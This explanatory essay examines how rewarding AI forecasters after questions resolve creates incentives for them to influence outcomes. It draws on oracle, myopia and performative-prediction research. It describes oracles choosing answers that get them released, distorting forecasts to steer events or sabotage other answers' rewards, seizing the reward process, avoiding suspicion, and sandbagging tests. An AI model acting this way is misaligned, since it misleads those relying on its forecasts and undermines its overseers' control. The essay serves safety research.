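# Rewarding AI forecasts when questions resolve: long horizons and the incentive to influence outcomes

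## Oracles, episodes and how forecasts are scored

An AI forecasting system answers questions about the future, such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates before June, with a probability. Once the date has passed, developers can compare the answer with what happened and use the comparison to train the system to answer more accurately. This works well enough for questions that settle in a week. Questions that take years to settle are harder, because people read the answer in the meantime and act on it, and the system may also keep answering and acting, so its score depends partly on the effects of its own answer. Research on this problem draws on older work about "oracles", on reinforcement learning and on the statistics of scoring forecasts.

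### Why people wanted oracles

An oracle is an AI system whose only intended output is answers to questions. *Oracle AI*, an entry in the LessWrong forum's wiki, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The usual contrast is with an agent, which runs code, sends messages or spends money on its own. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) worried that a superintelligent system with flawed goals would have great power to steer the future towards those goals. Solving this problem in general had proved harder than expected, and a system that can only answer questions seemed to pose a smaller one, though they still found it considerable. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, add that such a system might be powerful enough to do decisive work while its narrow domain makes it easier to align with what its developers intend.

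Even a perfectly contained oracle can be dangerous, because people read its answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume that the oracle can affect the outside world only through a text channel. In their model, the oracle picks one output from a list, and at least one item on the list would eventually lead people to release the oracle. Release brings the highest possible reward, so a reward-maximising oracle picks that item. They assume that such an output exists, and the model gives no estimate of how likely one is in a real system. They assume the worst because a design that is safe in that case is also safe in easier ones.

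An AI's forecast can affect the outcome even if the AI never escapes. For example, a trusted forecast that share prices will rise can lead people to buy shares, which pushes prices up.

### Training by reward

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, a person or a program scores the result with a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make answers that earned more reward more probable in similar situations. Developers repeat this many times. One round, from the opening situation to the reward, is an episode. What counts as a round is partly a matter of labelling. Carlsmith's *Two concepts of an "episode"* gives the examples of a game of chess for a chess program and a conversation with a user for a chatbot. Because the label doesn't determine which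 consequences affect the reward, he uses a separate term, the incentivized episode, for the period after an action that contains the consequences training directly rewards or punishes.

A forecaster can't be rewarded until the question resolves, meaning that a known outcome settles it. The resolution date is the day this happens, and the resolver is the person, institution or program that declares the result. Vague questions are hard to resolve. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking a system built by FutureSearch whether US respiratory infections will halve by 2040. The system answered 7%, partly because the United States has no routine, population-wide count of colds, so a real halving might be hard to demonstrate. A forecast on that question therefore depends partly on how infections are recorded. Armstrong and O'Rourke restrict the oracle they train on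 real outcomes to questions that people can specify fully in advance, because an automatic system must be able to score the answer.

### The Brier loss

The common score for a yes-or-no question is the Brier loss, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who reports 0.7 gets a loss of (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always reports 0.5 gets a loss of 0.25 on every question. To turn the loss into a reward, developers flip its sign.

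The differences in Brier score between good forecasters are small. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* gives difficulty-adjusted scores from ForecastBench, the institute's running test of AI forecasters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an October 2024 model, scored 0.117, and a preview of Grok 4.20 scored 0.102 a year later. Superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, were then 0.017 ahead of the best models.

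The squaring has a purpose. Suppose a forecaster believes that the event has probability *q* and reports *p*. The expected loss is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term does not contain *p*, so the report affects only (*p* − *q*)², which is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise. The forecaster therefore does best by reporting its real belief. If *q* = 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 for an honest report and 0.25 for a report of either 0.5 or 0.9. Using the unsquared gap as the penalty would encourage exaggeration, because the expected penalty at *q* = 0.7 would be 0.42 for an honest report and 0.30 for a report of 1.

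A score with this honesty property is a proper scoring rule. Armstrong and O'Rourke state the definition for any measurable quantity *F*, such as a share price in three months: the expected score is highest when the report *o* equals the expected value of *F*. They also give a recipe. Take any smooth curve *g* that bends upwards everywhere, and

*S*(*F*, *o*) = *g*(*o*) + (*F* − *o*)*g*′(*o*)

is proper. A picture explains why. If *m* is the expected value of *F*, the expected score is the height, at the point *m*, of the straight line that touches the curve at *o*. Such a line runs below the curve except where it touches, so the forecaster gets the greatest height by touching at *m* itself. Choosing *g*(*o*) = *o*² produces −(*F* − *o*)² plus a term *F*², and −(*F* − *o*)² is the Brier loss with its sign flipped.

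The argument so far treats *q* as fixed while the forecaster chooses *p*. Armstrong and O'Rourke discard the *F*² term because the oracle has no influence over it, which is fair in the design they propose, where nobody reads the answers that earn reward. If people read the report and react, *q* moves with *p*. The leftover term *q*(1 − *q*) is 0.25 for a coin toss and just under 0.01 for an event that is 99% certain. A report that makes the event more predictable lowers this term, so the proof of honesty no longer holds.

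### Myopia

In this literature, myopia means caring only about what happens within the current training episode. Here, a system "cares" about an outcome if its choices depend on how it expects them to affect that outcome.

Safety researchers liked the idea because much of what they fear involves giving something up now to gain later. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes deception as sacrificing reward now for reward later, which a system that puts no weight on later reward has no reason to do. But the same essay holds that limiting a system's time horizon fails in several ways to rule out deception. Rubi and Johannes consider an oracle whose objective covers every prediction it will ever make. If it maximizes total accuracy, it does best with a rapid stream of easy questions, so it gains by steering people into asking them. An oracle that minimizes total inaccuracy does best if nobody asks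 it anything again. Both have a reason, which a myopic oracle lacks, to skew their current answers in order to influence later questions.

Armstrong and O'Rourke rely on the same property in a design where the oracle can only choose from a short list of permitted answers. The oracle must be rewarded only for its next answer, because otherwise it might give a series of answers that are each harmless alone but together bring about its release.

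Rubi and Johannes judge myopia "quite likely necessary" for a safe oracle and perhaps close to sufficient, but say they know of no method that can guarantee it or check for it. Work on myopic training continues. Filan (2025) interviewed David Lindner of Google DeepMind about Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which optimises a system's individual actions against a human's sense of whether those actions are generally good. MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system takes several steps to exploit flaws in its reward.

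Forecasting fits badly with short episodes, however. Rubi and Johannes are not optimistic about making an oracle myopic by limiting its time horizon, so that its objective covers only the next hour or day. If only resolved questions count, every question has to resolve within that window, which sharply limits what people can ask. If open questions also count, scored on their outlook when the window closes, the oracle can gain by influencing that outlook, and it can start doing so immediately.

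### Incentives and motives

*Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition. Myopic training is an incentive and concerns which consequences affect the reward, while myopic cognition is a motive and concerns what the trained model has come to care about. Developers can try to set the incentive, but they can only hope that it produces the motive.

Carlsmith illustrates the gap with a model that developers train to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. The model could learn the goal "maximize gold coins in the next ten minutes" or "maximize gold coins over all time". If both goals earn the same reward during training, which one it learns depends on something else, perhaps on which is simpler for the network to represent. He compares this to evolution, which has run for a few billion years and so cannot have selected anyone for the effects of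 their actions a trillion years from now, yet some people plan on that scale.

A sceptical commenter on *Non-myopia stories* asks why a model would care about what happens after the episode if it never gets a reward for it. It is reasonable to assume by default that it wouldn't, and Rubi and Johannes find it at least plausible that ordinary oracle training ends in myopia. They are cautious because, as the discussion under their post explains, no gradient pushes towards myopia. Training that ignores the distant future doesn't penalise a model for caring about it, as long as caring doesn't reduce its reward.

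Similarly, the algebra of the Brier loss shows that honest reports earn the best expected score when reports don't affect outcomes, but not that the trained model is trying to be honest. A model that reports its real estimates and a model that works out which report will score best give identical answers on such questions, so training can't select between them. Rubi and Johannes see some reason to expect the honest model, because both models must estimate the probabilities, and the score-maximiser must then do an extra calculation that doesn't improve its score. Simplicity therefore favours the harmless motive here, though in the gold coins example it might favour the goal with no time limit. Neither argument comes with experimental evidence, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on either.

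If an AI is rewarded ten minutes after making a forecast, it would develop a motive that extends years ahead only by an accident of training. Delaying the reward for years also changes the incentive.

### A question about 2031

As of late 2026, AI forecasters are roughly as good as the best humans on questions that resolve within weeks or months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July, found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute last collected human forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation, and it interprets the results more as parity than as an AI lead. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts and so has a stake in the matter, disputes how the benchmark sorts and sources its questions. In September, an AI won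 the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, for the first time, and Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AIs came second and fifth.

That tournament runs over four months. Nobody has comparable evidence about forecasts over years because, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, scientists don't want to wait fifty years for their results. But people are already acting on AI forecasts. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a cofounder of the forecasting company Mantic says that customers use its system when making trading decisions, and guesses that this is having a small effect on markets.

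Suppose that in October 2026 a health ministry asks an oracle whether regulators will have approved a vaccine against the common cold by the end of 2031. The oracle answers 0.1. In January 2032, more than five years later, its developer looks up the approvals, computes a loss of 0.01 if there is no vaccine or 0.81 if there is one, and updates the weights. A ministry that reads 0.1 may well spend its money on something else, which makes a vaccine less likely and the answer more accurate. Other laboratories may also read the forecast, and the same system may advise some of them during those years. If the loss is 0.01, the update reinforces the answer equally whether the oracle foresaw the outcome or helped to cause it.

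The developer wanted a system whose only goal is to answer the question in front of it. But the reward depends on five years of consequences, so a system that took them into account would probably score better than one that ignored them. Scoring the answer in 2027 would avoid the wait, but nobody would know yet whether there will be a vaccine, so the developer would have to use somebody's opinion instead of the outcome.

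## How a late reward lengthens the episode

Suppose the oracle answers the health ministry in October 2026, but the developer waits for the real outcome and gives the reward in January 2032. The episode seems to last only the few seconds it takes the ministry to ask and the oracle to answer. Carlsmith calls this the intuitive episode, a natural-seeming stretch of activity that developers have decided to call an episode.

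The incentivized episode is much longer, because it includes every consequence of the answer that occurs before the we​ight update and affects that update. Carlsmith gives the example of a training run from 1 January to 1 July 2023. Its incentivized episode may be much shorter than six months, but it can't be longer, because nothing that happens after the run can affect an update.

He worries that people will see a short intuitive episode and assume that the incentivized one is short too. That assumption already fails for language models. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so someone might call each token an episode. The incentivized episode is longer, because the usual training also rewards computation that helps the model predict later tokens.

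### From the answer to the update

Call the time of the answer *t* and the time of the reward *T*. At *t* the oracle reports a probability *p*. At *T* the developer records the outcome *z*, which is 1 or 0, and computes the reward −(*p* − *z*)². The report can't change after *t*, but the outcome is still open, and people who read the report may do things that affect it. The reward is therefore really

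−(*p* − *z*(*p*))²,

where *p* appears once as a claim about the world and once as a cause of what happens in it. The formula has no term for why *z* came out as it did.

If *T* is ten minutes after *t*, hardly anyone has time to read the answer and act on it, but five years is long enough for the ministry to move its money elsewhere. The longer delay brings the effects of the oracle's influence into training. It doesn't create that influence, since the ministry might move its money whether or not anyone ever scores the forecast. The delay would make no difference for a question about the date of an eclipse, which the forecast can't change.

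This does not mean that training pushes the oracle to care about anything after *T*. Carlsmith considers a model whose episodes last a month. Training punishes the model for ignoring the consequences its actions have within that month, but cannot punish it for ignoring distant galaxies in the year five trillion. Training would penalise the model if it sacrificed reward within the month for the sake of those galaxies, but not if it deliberately earned high rewards to protect its long-term goal from being trained away.

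Still, Carlsmith suspects that longer episodes make goals beyond the episode somewhat more likely, mainly because the model gets more practice at reasoning about distant consequences. A forecaster needs that practice to answer questions about 2031 even if its reward arrives within minutes, so for forecasters this reason is less specific to late rewards. Carlsmith also has a "very hazy" intuition that a model trained to care about a year is more likely to end up caring about the indefinite future than one trained to care about five minutes, but he doesn't know how to justify it.

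The clearer effect of a late reward is that a system has more time to gain something before the episode ends. In Carlsmith's month-long case, a reward-seeking model has an incentive to support any attempt to seize control of the reward process that would bring it more reward within the month. The oracle's deadline is more than five years away, so the same incentive would extend to attempts that take years.

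### A one-day wait

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for live training, in which a model answers questions that are still open and learns from its stored answers when the reward comes later. The system collects upcoming events from 72 websites and turns them into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the day's highest temperature in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F. Another language model removes questions that are vague, useless or sensitive. About 2,000 remain on a typical day, and the system keeps 500 that cover a balanced range of subjects.

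At 20:00 the system releases questions that should resolve the next day. The model must search the web at least once before it gives a probability. It answers each question four times, with some randomness in its answers. The system saves the searches, the results and the final probabilities to disk. The following evening it looks up the outcomes, adds a reward to each saved answer and updates the model's weights. The reward is the negative Brier loss, and an answer without a valid probability gets −1, the worst possible score.

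Han and colleagues trained three small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, for eight consecutive days and tested each day's saved versions on the same new questions. Accuracy generally rose with training, while the Brier loss and the calibration error (the gap between stated probabilities and how often events happen) fell. Results were more mixed on a separate test with other question formats, such as multiple choice and numerical estimates. One model rose from 13.6 to 34.5 out of 100, another rose from 0 to 43.7, and the third fell from 55.0 to 52.1. The test covered relatively easy questions from a single day. The model that began at 0 had mostly failed to follow the required answer format, so some of its gain probably came from learning to do so.

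Even with a one-day wait, the system couldn't find the outcome of 35.65% of questions on the scheduled evening over a five-day period, often because the source had not yet published it. Waiting one more evening cut this to 20%. The training runs discarded the unresolved questions, and Han and colleagues leave longer delays to future work.

The experiment shows that a reward added later to a stored answer can improve a model's forecasts. It offers no evidence that models learn to influence outcomes, because they had little chance to do so. Their answers were stored on a disk, and a forecast can't change the temperature in Dallas. But the update would work the same way if people had read the answers and reacted to them.

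If the wait were five years and everything else stayed the same, the system would have stored answers to about 913,000 questions, or 3.65 million answers in all, before the first reward arrived. Rewards would then arrive every evening, each for an answer given five years earlier. If the developer had published the answers, each would have had five years to affect the outcome it predicted, and many would have affected the outcomes that other answers predicted.

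### Discounting the reward

Reinforcement learning often gives later rewards less weight, which looks like a way to stop a system caring about 2032. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from an AI safety organisation, explains the standard calculation. Training reinforces an action in proportion to its return,

*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …,

where *r* is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is usually a little below 1.

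A forecast that earns one reward after *n* days has only one term in this sum, γⁿ*r*. With a discount factor of 0.99 a day and a wait of 1,826 days, γⁿ is about 0.00000001. The reward for every possible answer shrinks by this same factor. If the vaccine never arrives, an answer of 0.1 still scores better than an answer of 0.9, whose loss is 81 times as large. An answer that scores well because it influenced the outcome also keeps its advantage.

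The discount would have no effect in FutureWorld's training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO subtracts the average reward of the four answers to a question from each answer's reward, then divides by the spread of the four rewards. Multiplying all four rewards by the same number scales the average and the spread equally, so the result doesn't change. Other algorithms don't rescale rewards this way, so a heavy discount would shrink their updates to almost nothing. That would equally weaken the incentives to influence the outcome and to be accurate, because both come from the same reward.

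Discounting can change the ranking when the resolution date isn't fixed. The vaccine question resolves early if regulators approve a vaccine in 2028. An oracle that answered 0.1 would then receive a loss of 0.81. Discounting shrinks later losses, so the oracle would do better if the approval slipped to 2030. With γ at 0.99 a day, that two-year delay would cut the discounted loss by a factor of more than a thousand. A discount meant to reduce the weight on future losses would therefore give the oracle a new incentive to delay an event it had forecast as unlikely.

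### Which answers get the credit

All four answers to a FutureWorld question are scored against the same outcome. Suppose a developer uses the same method for the vaccine question and gives the ministry one of the four answers at random. Suppose also that the chance of a vaccine is 40% if the ministry reads 0.5 and 20% if it reads 0.1. An answer of 0.5 has a loss of 0.25 whatever happens. An answer of 0.1 has an expected loss of 0.33 if the ministry reads 0.5, and 0.17 if it reads 0.1.

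If the oracle gave only one answer and the ministry always read it, 0.1 would beat 0.5 by 0.17 to 0.25. With four answers, the credit for influencing the ministry is diluted. If one of the four is 0.1 and the others are 0.5, the ministry reads 0.1 only a quarter of the time, and the expected loss of 0.1 is 0.29. That is better than 0.33 but still worse than 0.25, so on average training favours 0.5. If two of the four are 0.1, the answers tie. If three are, the loss of 0.1 falls to 0.21 and it wins. The dilution therefore protects against an influential answer while that answer is rare, and does less as it becomes common. (These figures leave out GRPO's division by the spread, which changes the size of the updates.)

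Comparing answers with one another also creates an incentive to lower the other answers' rewards. Redwood Research points out that if one attempt in a GRPO group found a way to sabotage the others' rewards, training would select for the sabotage. In the vaccine example, an answer of 0.5 can't improve its own loss. But when the ministry reads it, the expected loss of any answer of 0.1 in the group rises from 0.17 to 0.33, so 0.5 does better by comparison. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so an effect that improves all four rewards equally earns no credit.

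Answers to other questions get no credit. The vaccine forecast might discourage investors and so make a stored forecast about a drug company's share price more accurate. The reward for that goes to the share-price answer and does not affect the update to the vaccine answer.

This depends on the algorithm, however. Carlsmith discusses a toy experiment by Krueger and colleagues (2020) that resembles a game in which, each day, an agent either takes 1 point or gives 10 points to the next day's agent. Simple policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, learned to take the point. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action has earned, sometimes learned to give about 90% of the time. An agent that usually gives also usually receives, so the estimate for giving is high even though the points come from the previous day's gift. A form of training that selects among whole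 models also favoured giving. Similarly, a developer who ran several oracles for years and kept the one with the best overall record would reward answers that made other questions easier. Carlsmith expects this kind of selection to be weaker than the ordinary updates.

The number of actions that share the reward also matters. Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward with the current one, which need not match a single conversation. An episode can therefore last years but contain few actions. Redwood thinks that an AI rewarded after one small job is unlikely to be able to disempower humanity before the reward arrives, while an AI that treats its whole deployment as a single episode has a much more plausible route to doing so. An oracle that answers the vaccine question once has only one action with which to influence the next five years. If it also writes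 the ministry a monthly update until the end of 2031, and all those updates share the final reward, it has more than sixty actions.

### The model that answered is gone

By January 2032 the developer will almost certainly have replaced the model that answered in 2026. Carlsmith similarly says "there isn't enough time" to train a model to maximise a company's profits by repeatedly letting it act, waiting a year and then rewarding it. With a five-year wait, a handful of consecutive rounds would take decades.

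Running many questions in parallel, as FutureWorld does, avoids some of the delay, but the old model will still have been replaced by the time its answers are scored. The developer could train the successor on the stored answers, and it would then learn to give the sort of answers that scored well between 2026 and 2032, including those that scored well by changing the outcome. But GRPO and similar algorithms work best on answers from the model being trained or a very recent version of it. A much newer model might not search for the same evidence or reason in the same way, so an old answer would be a poor guide to how its behaviour should change.

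For now, training on rewards that arrive five years late seems unlikely to be common. Waits of weeks or months are more practical, because the model may still be in training when the questions resolve. A developer could also give a provisional reward immediately and correct it as information comes in. Training could then continue without waiting, but the incentivized episode would last until the final correction. Developers could also avoid the wait by training on questions that have already resolved or by scoring each forecast against a later one.

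### Is the incentivized episode a confused idea?

Carlsmith describes the incentivized episode as a period for which we know "by definition" that training doesn't directly push the model to care about anything that happens after it. In a published objection to this definition, a critic replied that we know only which events can cause an update, and that those events could push the model towards all sorts of goals.

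Suppose developers could read a model's goals from its internal activity, and rewarded it immediately whenever it cared about the next century. The update would not depend on anything that happened after today, yet training would directly push the model towards a long-term goal. The same thing could happen by accident if models with some long-term goal tended to score better on short tasks. The critic suggests calling the period the "incentivizing episode", because that name describes where the incentive comes from and leaves open what the incentive is for.

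The objection seems right about the end of the episode. Carlsmith accepts that if managers reward an AI today for decisions that look good for long-term profit, the best-scoring AI may be one that really cares about long-term profit, and that it is then natural to say training pushes the AI towards that goal. He still uses "episode" for the period whose events can affect the update. So nothing after January 2032 can affect the oracle's reward for the vaccine question, but training might still make the oracle care about what happens after that date.

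The case against late rewards still holds despite the objection, because it concerns what happens before *T*. But the objection does make it less certain that early rewards are safe. A developer who rewards every forecast within ten minutes keeps the answer's later consequences out of the update, but still has to check what goals the model has learned.

### Whether reward-seeking stops when the question resolves

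Suppose training produces an oracle that wants reward. An on-episode reward-seeker wants only the reward that will reinforce its current answer, so it would try to do well on the vaccine question and lose interest once the question had resolved. A beyond-episode reward-seeker also wants reward for other episodes, perhaps for every answer given by a model with the same weights. It might distort its vaccine forecast to make other questions easier, or try to weaken the scoring system for its successors.

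In 2026, safety researchers discussed which of the two motives training is more likely to produce. One reason to expect the wider motive is that people write about an AI model as a single thing with a single name, and a model that has learned from such text may identify with all its copies. The two motives are also so similar that a small change could turn either into the other. Training favours the narrower motive when episodes interact, because a model that helps another episode at the expense of its own loses reward. When episodes are isolated, a model with the wider motive may lose no reward.

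One answer can affect the outcomes that many stored forecasts are scored on, and the Brier loss only weakly discourages the oracle from slightly distorting one forecast to improve its score on others. Suppose that the oracle's estimate of the chance of a vaccine is 0.10, but it reports 0.12 because this will lower its loss on other questions. If the report doesn't affect whether there is a vaccine, the distortion raises the expected loss on this question by (0.12 − 0.10)², or 0.0004. The actual loss will be roughly 0.01 or 0.77, depending on the outcome, so training would need a great many questions to distinguish such a small penalty from this variation.

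Redwood Research expects developers to notice on-episode reward-seekers fairly early, partly because such a system has only the current episode to act in and doesn't care about getting caught afterwards. This is less reassuring when the episode lasts five years, because an oracle whose score depends on what the ministry does until 2031 has a reason to avoid suspicion in 2027, when the developer could still withdraw the forecast. Redwood also doubts that short-term motives are stable in a system that reflects on its goals during deployment, since even a weak long-term goal gives the system a reason to preserve that goal, while a short-term goal gives it little.

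There is little evidence about how far ahead real reward-seeking models look. Apollo Research's *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers train a model on invented documents about what its graders prefer, then check whether its behaviour changes. The results so far fit both a model that pleases its graders as an end in itself and one that pleases them to serve a later goal. Apollo thinks the first description probably fits current models better.

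The method can also teach a model the wrong belief. Apollo's researchers tried to teach Kimi K2.5, an open model, that its developers would erase some of its abilities if it scored too well on a test, to see whether it would underperform on purpose. Sometimes the model instead concluded that the erasure had already happened, and did badly because it believed it was no longer able to do well. A similar test of an oracle's time horizon would have to change the oracle's belief about when its answer will be scored without changing its other beliefs.

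## How reading an answer changes the outcome it is scored on

A question is performative if its outcome depends on the answer given, as with the health ministry's question about a vaccine. On most such questions, the oracle minimizes its expected Brier loss by reporting a probability that it has reason to believe is wrong.

### The reaction function

The reaction function *f*(*p*) is the probability of the event once the oracle has announced *p*, including the effects of everything readers do in response. For an eclipse it is constant. In the vaccine example, the chance of a vaccine was 40% if the ministry read 0.5 and 20% if it read 0.1, and the straight line through those two points is *f*(*p*) = 0.15 + 0.5*p*.

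A fixed point is an answer that is still correct after people have read it and reacted, so *f*(*p*) = *p*. On this line the fixed point is 0.3, because the vaccine has a 30% chance if the ministry reads 0.3.

If *f* is continuous, it has at least one fixed point, because a curve that runs from the left edge of a square to the right edge has to meet the diagonal. It can have more than one. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper's AI that forecasts a bank run, and readers who consider the forecast when deciding whether to withdraw their money. The reaction function in this example has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so the AI has three correct answers to choose from.

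There may also be no correct answer. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a stylised Covid example in which policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of a large outbreak is above 0.5. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, which otherwise always happens, so an outbreak follows any forecast of 0.5 or lower and never follows a higher one. The forecaster's best option is to announce exactly 0.5 and take a loss of 0.25, even though the forecast fully determines the outcome.

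### The report with the lowest loss

Suppose the reaction function is a straight line, *f*(*p*) = *a* + *bp*, where *a* is the chance of the event after an announcement of 0 and *b* is how much that chance changes per unit change in the announcement. The fixed point is then *a*/(1 − *b*).

The expected Brier loss has the same two parts as before, with *f*(*p*) in place of the fixed belief *q*:

(*p* − *f*(*p*))² + *f*(*p*)(1 − *f*(*p*)).

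The first part penalises error and the second penalises uncertainty. Substituting the straight line gives

(1 − 2*b*)*p*² + (*b* − 2*a*)*p* + *a*.

If *b* is below 1/2, this curve is a bowl, and its lowest point is at

*p* = (2*a* − *b*) / (2(1 − 2*b*)).

If the formula gives a number below 0 or above 1, the best report is 0 or 1.

If *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.4, the ministry is slightly less responsive than before. The fixed point is then 0.33, but the formula gives 0.

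| Announced probability | Chance of a vaccine | Penalty for error | Penalty for uncertainty | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 |
| 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.006 | 0.202 | 0.208 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.010 | 0.240 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.160 | 0.240 | 0.400 |

Announcing 0 adds 0.040 to the oracle's expected penalty, because the forecast is wrong by 20 percentage points. It also removes 0.062, because an event with a 20% chance is easier to predict than one with a 33% chance. The oracle can work out that the true chance will be 20%, so its report is neither honest nor self-consistent. The ministry gets a false number, and the vaccine becomes less likely than it would have been after a correct forecast.

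Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, solves the same linear case in a form that shows the direction of the distortion. If *p*\* is the fixed point, the best report differs from it by

*b*(*p*\* − ½) / (1 − 2*b*).

If *b* is positive, the oracle exaggerates, reporting too low a number when the fixed point is below one half and too high a number when it is above. The exaggeration grows quickly as *b* approaches 1/2. Once *b* reaches 1/2, the expected loss no longer curves upward, and the best report is 0 for any fixed point below one half and 1 for any above. On the line 0.15 + 0.5*p*, for example, reporting 0 has an expected loss of 0.15, compared with 0.21 for reporting the fixed point.

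When people react against a forecast, *b* is negative and the distortion reverses, pulling the best report toward one half. With *f*(*p*) = 0.9 − 0.5*p*, the fixed point is 0.6 and the best report is 0.575. Chan finds the same reversal in a model where confident forecasts make the event less predictable, as when a candidate seems certain to win and supporters stay at home. So a developer who doesn't know how people will react can't correct the forecasts by adjusting them all in one direction.

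### How far the result generalises

These distortions aren't limited to the Brier loss or to straight-line reaction functions. A score is strictly proper if the honest report is the only best report when reports don't affect the outcome. For any such score and any fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a reaction function that has only that fixed point and under which some other report scores better.

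The proof starts from a world in which every announcement comes true. Every announcement is then honest, and the forecaster scores best by choosing one that makes the outcome more predictable. If the forecaster's influence is then weakened very slightly, so that only one announcement is exactly correct, every score changes only a little. The announcement that makes the outcome more predictable therefore still scores higher, although it is now slightly false.

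They also prove that such cases are the norm. For the Brier loss, any best report between 0 and 1 satisfies

*p* − *f*(*p*) = *f*′(*p*)(*p* − ½),

where *f*′(*p*) is the slope of the reaction function. The left side is the error in the report. It is zero only if the report is exactly one half or a small change in the report would have no effect on the event. If nature draws the reaction function at random from a reasonably smooth distribution, the chance that a fixed point meets either condition is zero.

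The same equation implies that if the slope of *f* always stays between −*b* and *b*, the best report is wrong by at most *b*/2. If *b* is below 1, the report is also within *b*/(2(1 − *b*)) of the fixed point. (Oesterheld and colleagues state these bounds for the distance between probability distributions, which on a yes-or-no question is √2 times the gap in the event's probability.) The example with *b* = 0.4 reaches both limits, at 0.20 and 0.33. With *b* = 0.01, both limits are about 0.005. An oracle with little influence over an event will therefore report a nearly correct probability even if it only maximises its score.

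However, a forecast with a small error can still have a large influence on the outcome. In the simulations by Oesterheld and colleagues, the largest possible error on yes-or-no questions falls again when *b* is above 0.5, because the chance of the event then closely follows the announcement. Suppose the fixed point is still 0.33 but *b* is 0.9. The oracle announces 0, which lowers the chance of a vaccine to about 3% and makes the forecast almost perfectly accurate.

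Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated questions with five possible outcomes, using randomly generated linear reaction functions. Across the 948 runs that finished, the distance between the best-scoring report and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10 and exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of runs. This distance combines the errors in all five probabilities. It was only weakly correlated with the strength of the forecaster's influence (0.31), and the position of the fixed point mattered more.

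None of these reaction functions comes from data about real readers, so the simulations can't show how large the errors would be in practice. The theory also assumes that the forecaster knows its own reaction function and finds the best report exactly. A real model would have to learn roughly how people respond to its forecasts, and on five-year questions it would get very little feedback.

### Changing the score

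The usual alternative to the Brier loss is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Under this score, announcing 0 risks an infinite penalty. In the example with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.4, the best report rises to about 0.18, but the chance of a vaccine is then 0.27, so the report is still false.

A change to the score that looks harmless can reverse the distortion. The recipe for building a proper score from a curve *g*, applied to *g*(*p*) = *p*², gives the negative Brier loss plus a bonus of 1 if the event happens. The bonus doesn't change the best report for a forecaster without influence. But in the vaccine example it moves the best report from 0 to 1, because the oracle now also gains from making the vaccine more likely.

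For yes-or-no questions, it is possible to make the error as small as the developer likes. With a score built from any smooth curve *g*, the error in a best report between 0 and 1 is

*f*′(*p*) × *g*′(*p*)/*g*″(*p*),

so the developer needs a curve whose slope is small compared with its curvature. An exponential curve, *g*(*p*) = *e*^(*Kp*), keeps the error within *b*/*K*. To limit it to 0.01 when *b* is 0.4, *K* must be 40.

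However, the penalty for misreporting then varies widely with the true probability. With *K* = 40, the same small misreport lowers the expected score nearly 800 times as much when the true probability is 2/3 as when it is 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any score with this kind of guarantee has a similar problem, and warn that a model trained on one may be much worse at predicting probabilities where the penalty is small. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small. When influence is small, the worst-case error is at least proportional to it.

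Chan adds an audit to the ordinary score, with an expected penalty that grows as the report moves away from the correct probability. In the vaccine example, where the correct probability is the fixed point at 0.33, a penalty of half the squared distance from that point raises the best report from 0 to 0.24, and a penalty ten times as large raises it to 0.32. Chan doesn't know how to impose this penalty on an algorithm. The auditor would also need a way to tell that 0.33 was correct, and if one existed, the ministry would have much less need for the oracle.

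Boeken and colleagues propose removing the reward for predictability, so that only the error (*p* − *f*(*p*))² counts. Since *f* is unknown, the developer has to estimate this error from outcomes. Their estimator for yes-or-no questions needs at least two outcomes drawn from the same distribution after the same forecast. That might work for a forecast about many similar patients, but not for the vaccine question, which resolves only once.

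### Asking about each possible response

Another approach is to ask for a separate forecast for each decision the ministry might take. Boeken and colleagues show that this removes the circularity if the forecast affects the vaccine only through the ministry's decision and no hidden factor affects both the decision and the vaccine. The chance of a vaccine given the decision then no longer depends on the forecast, so each question has a single correct answer. In their Covid example, the correct forecasts are an outbreak without distancing and no outbreak with it.

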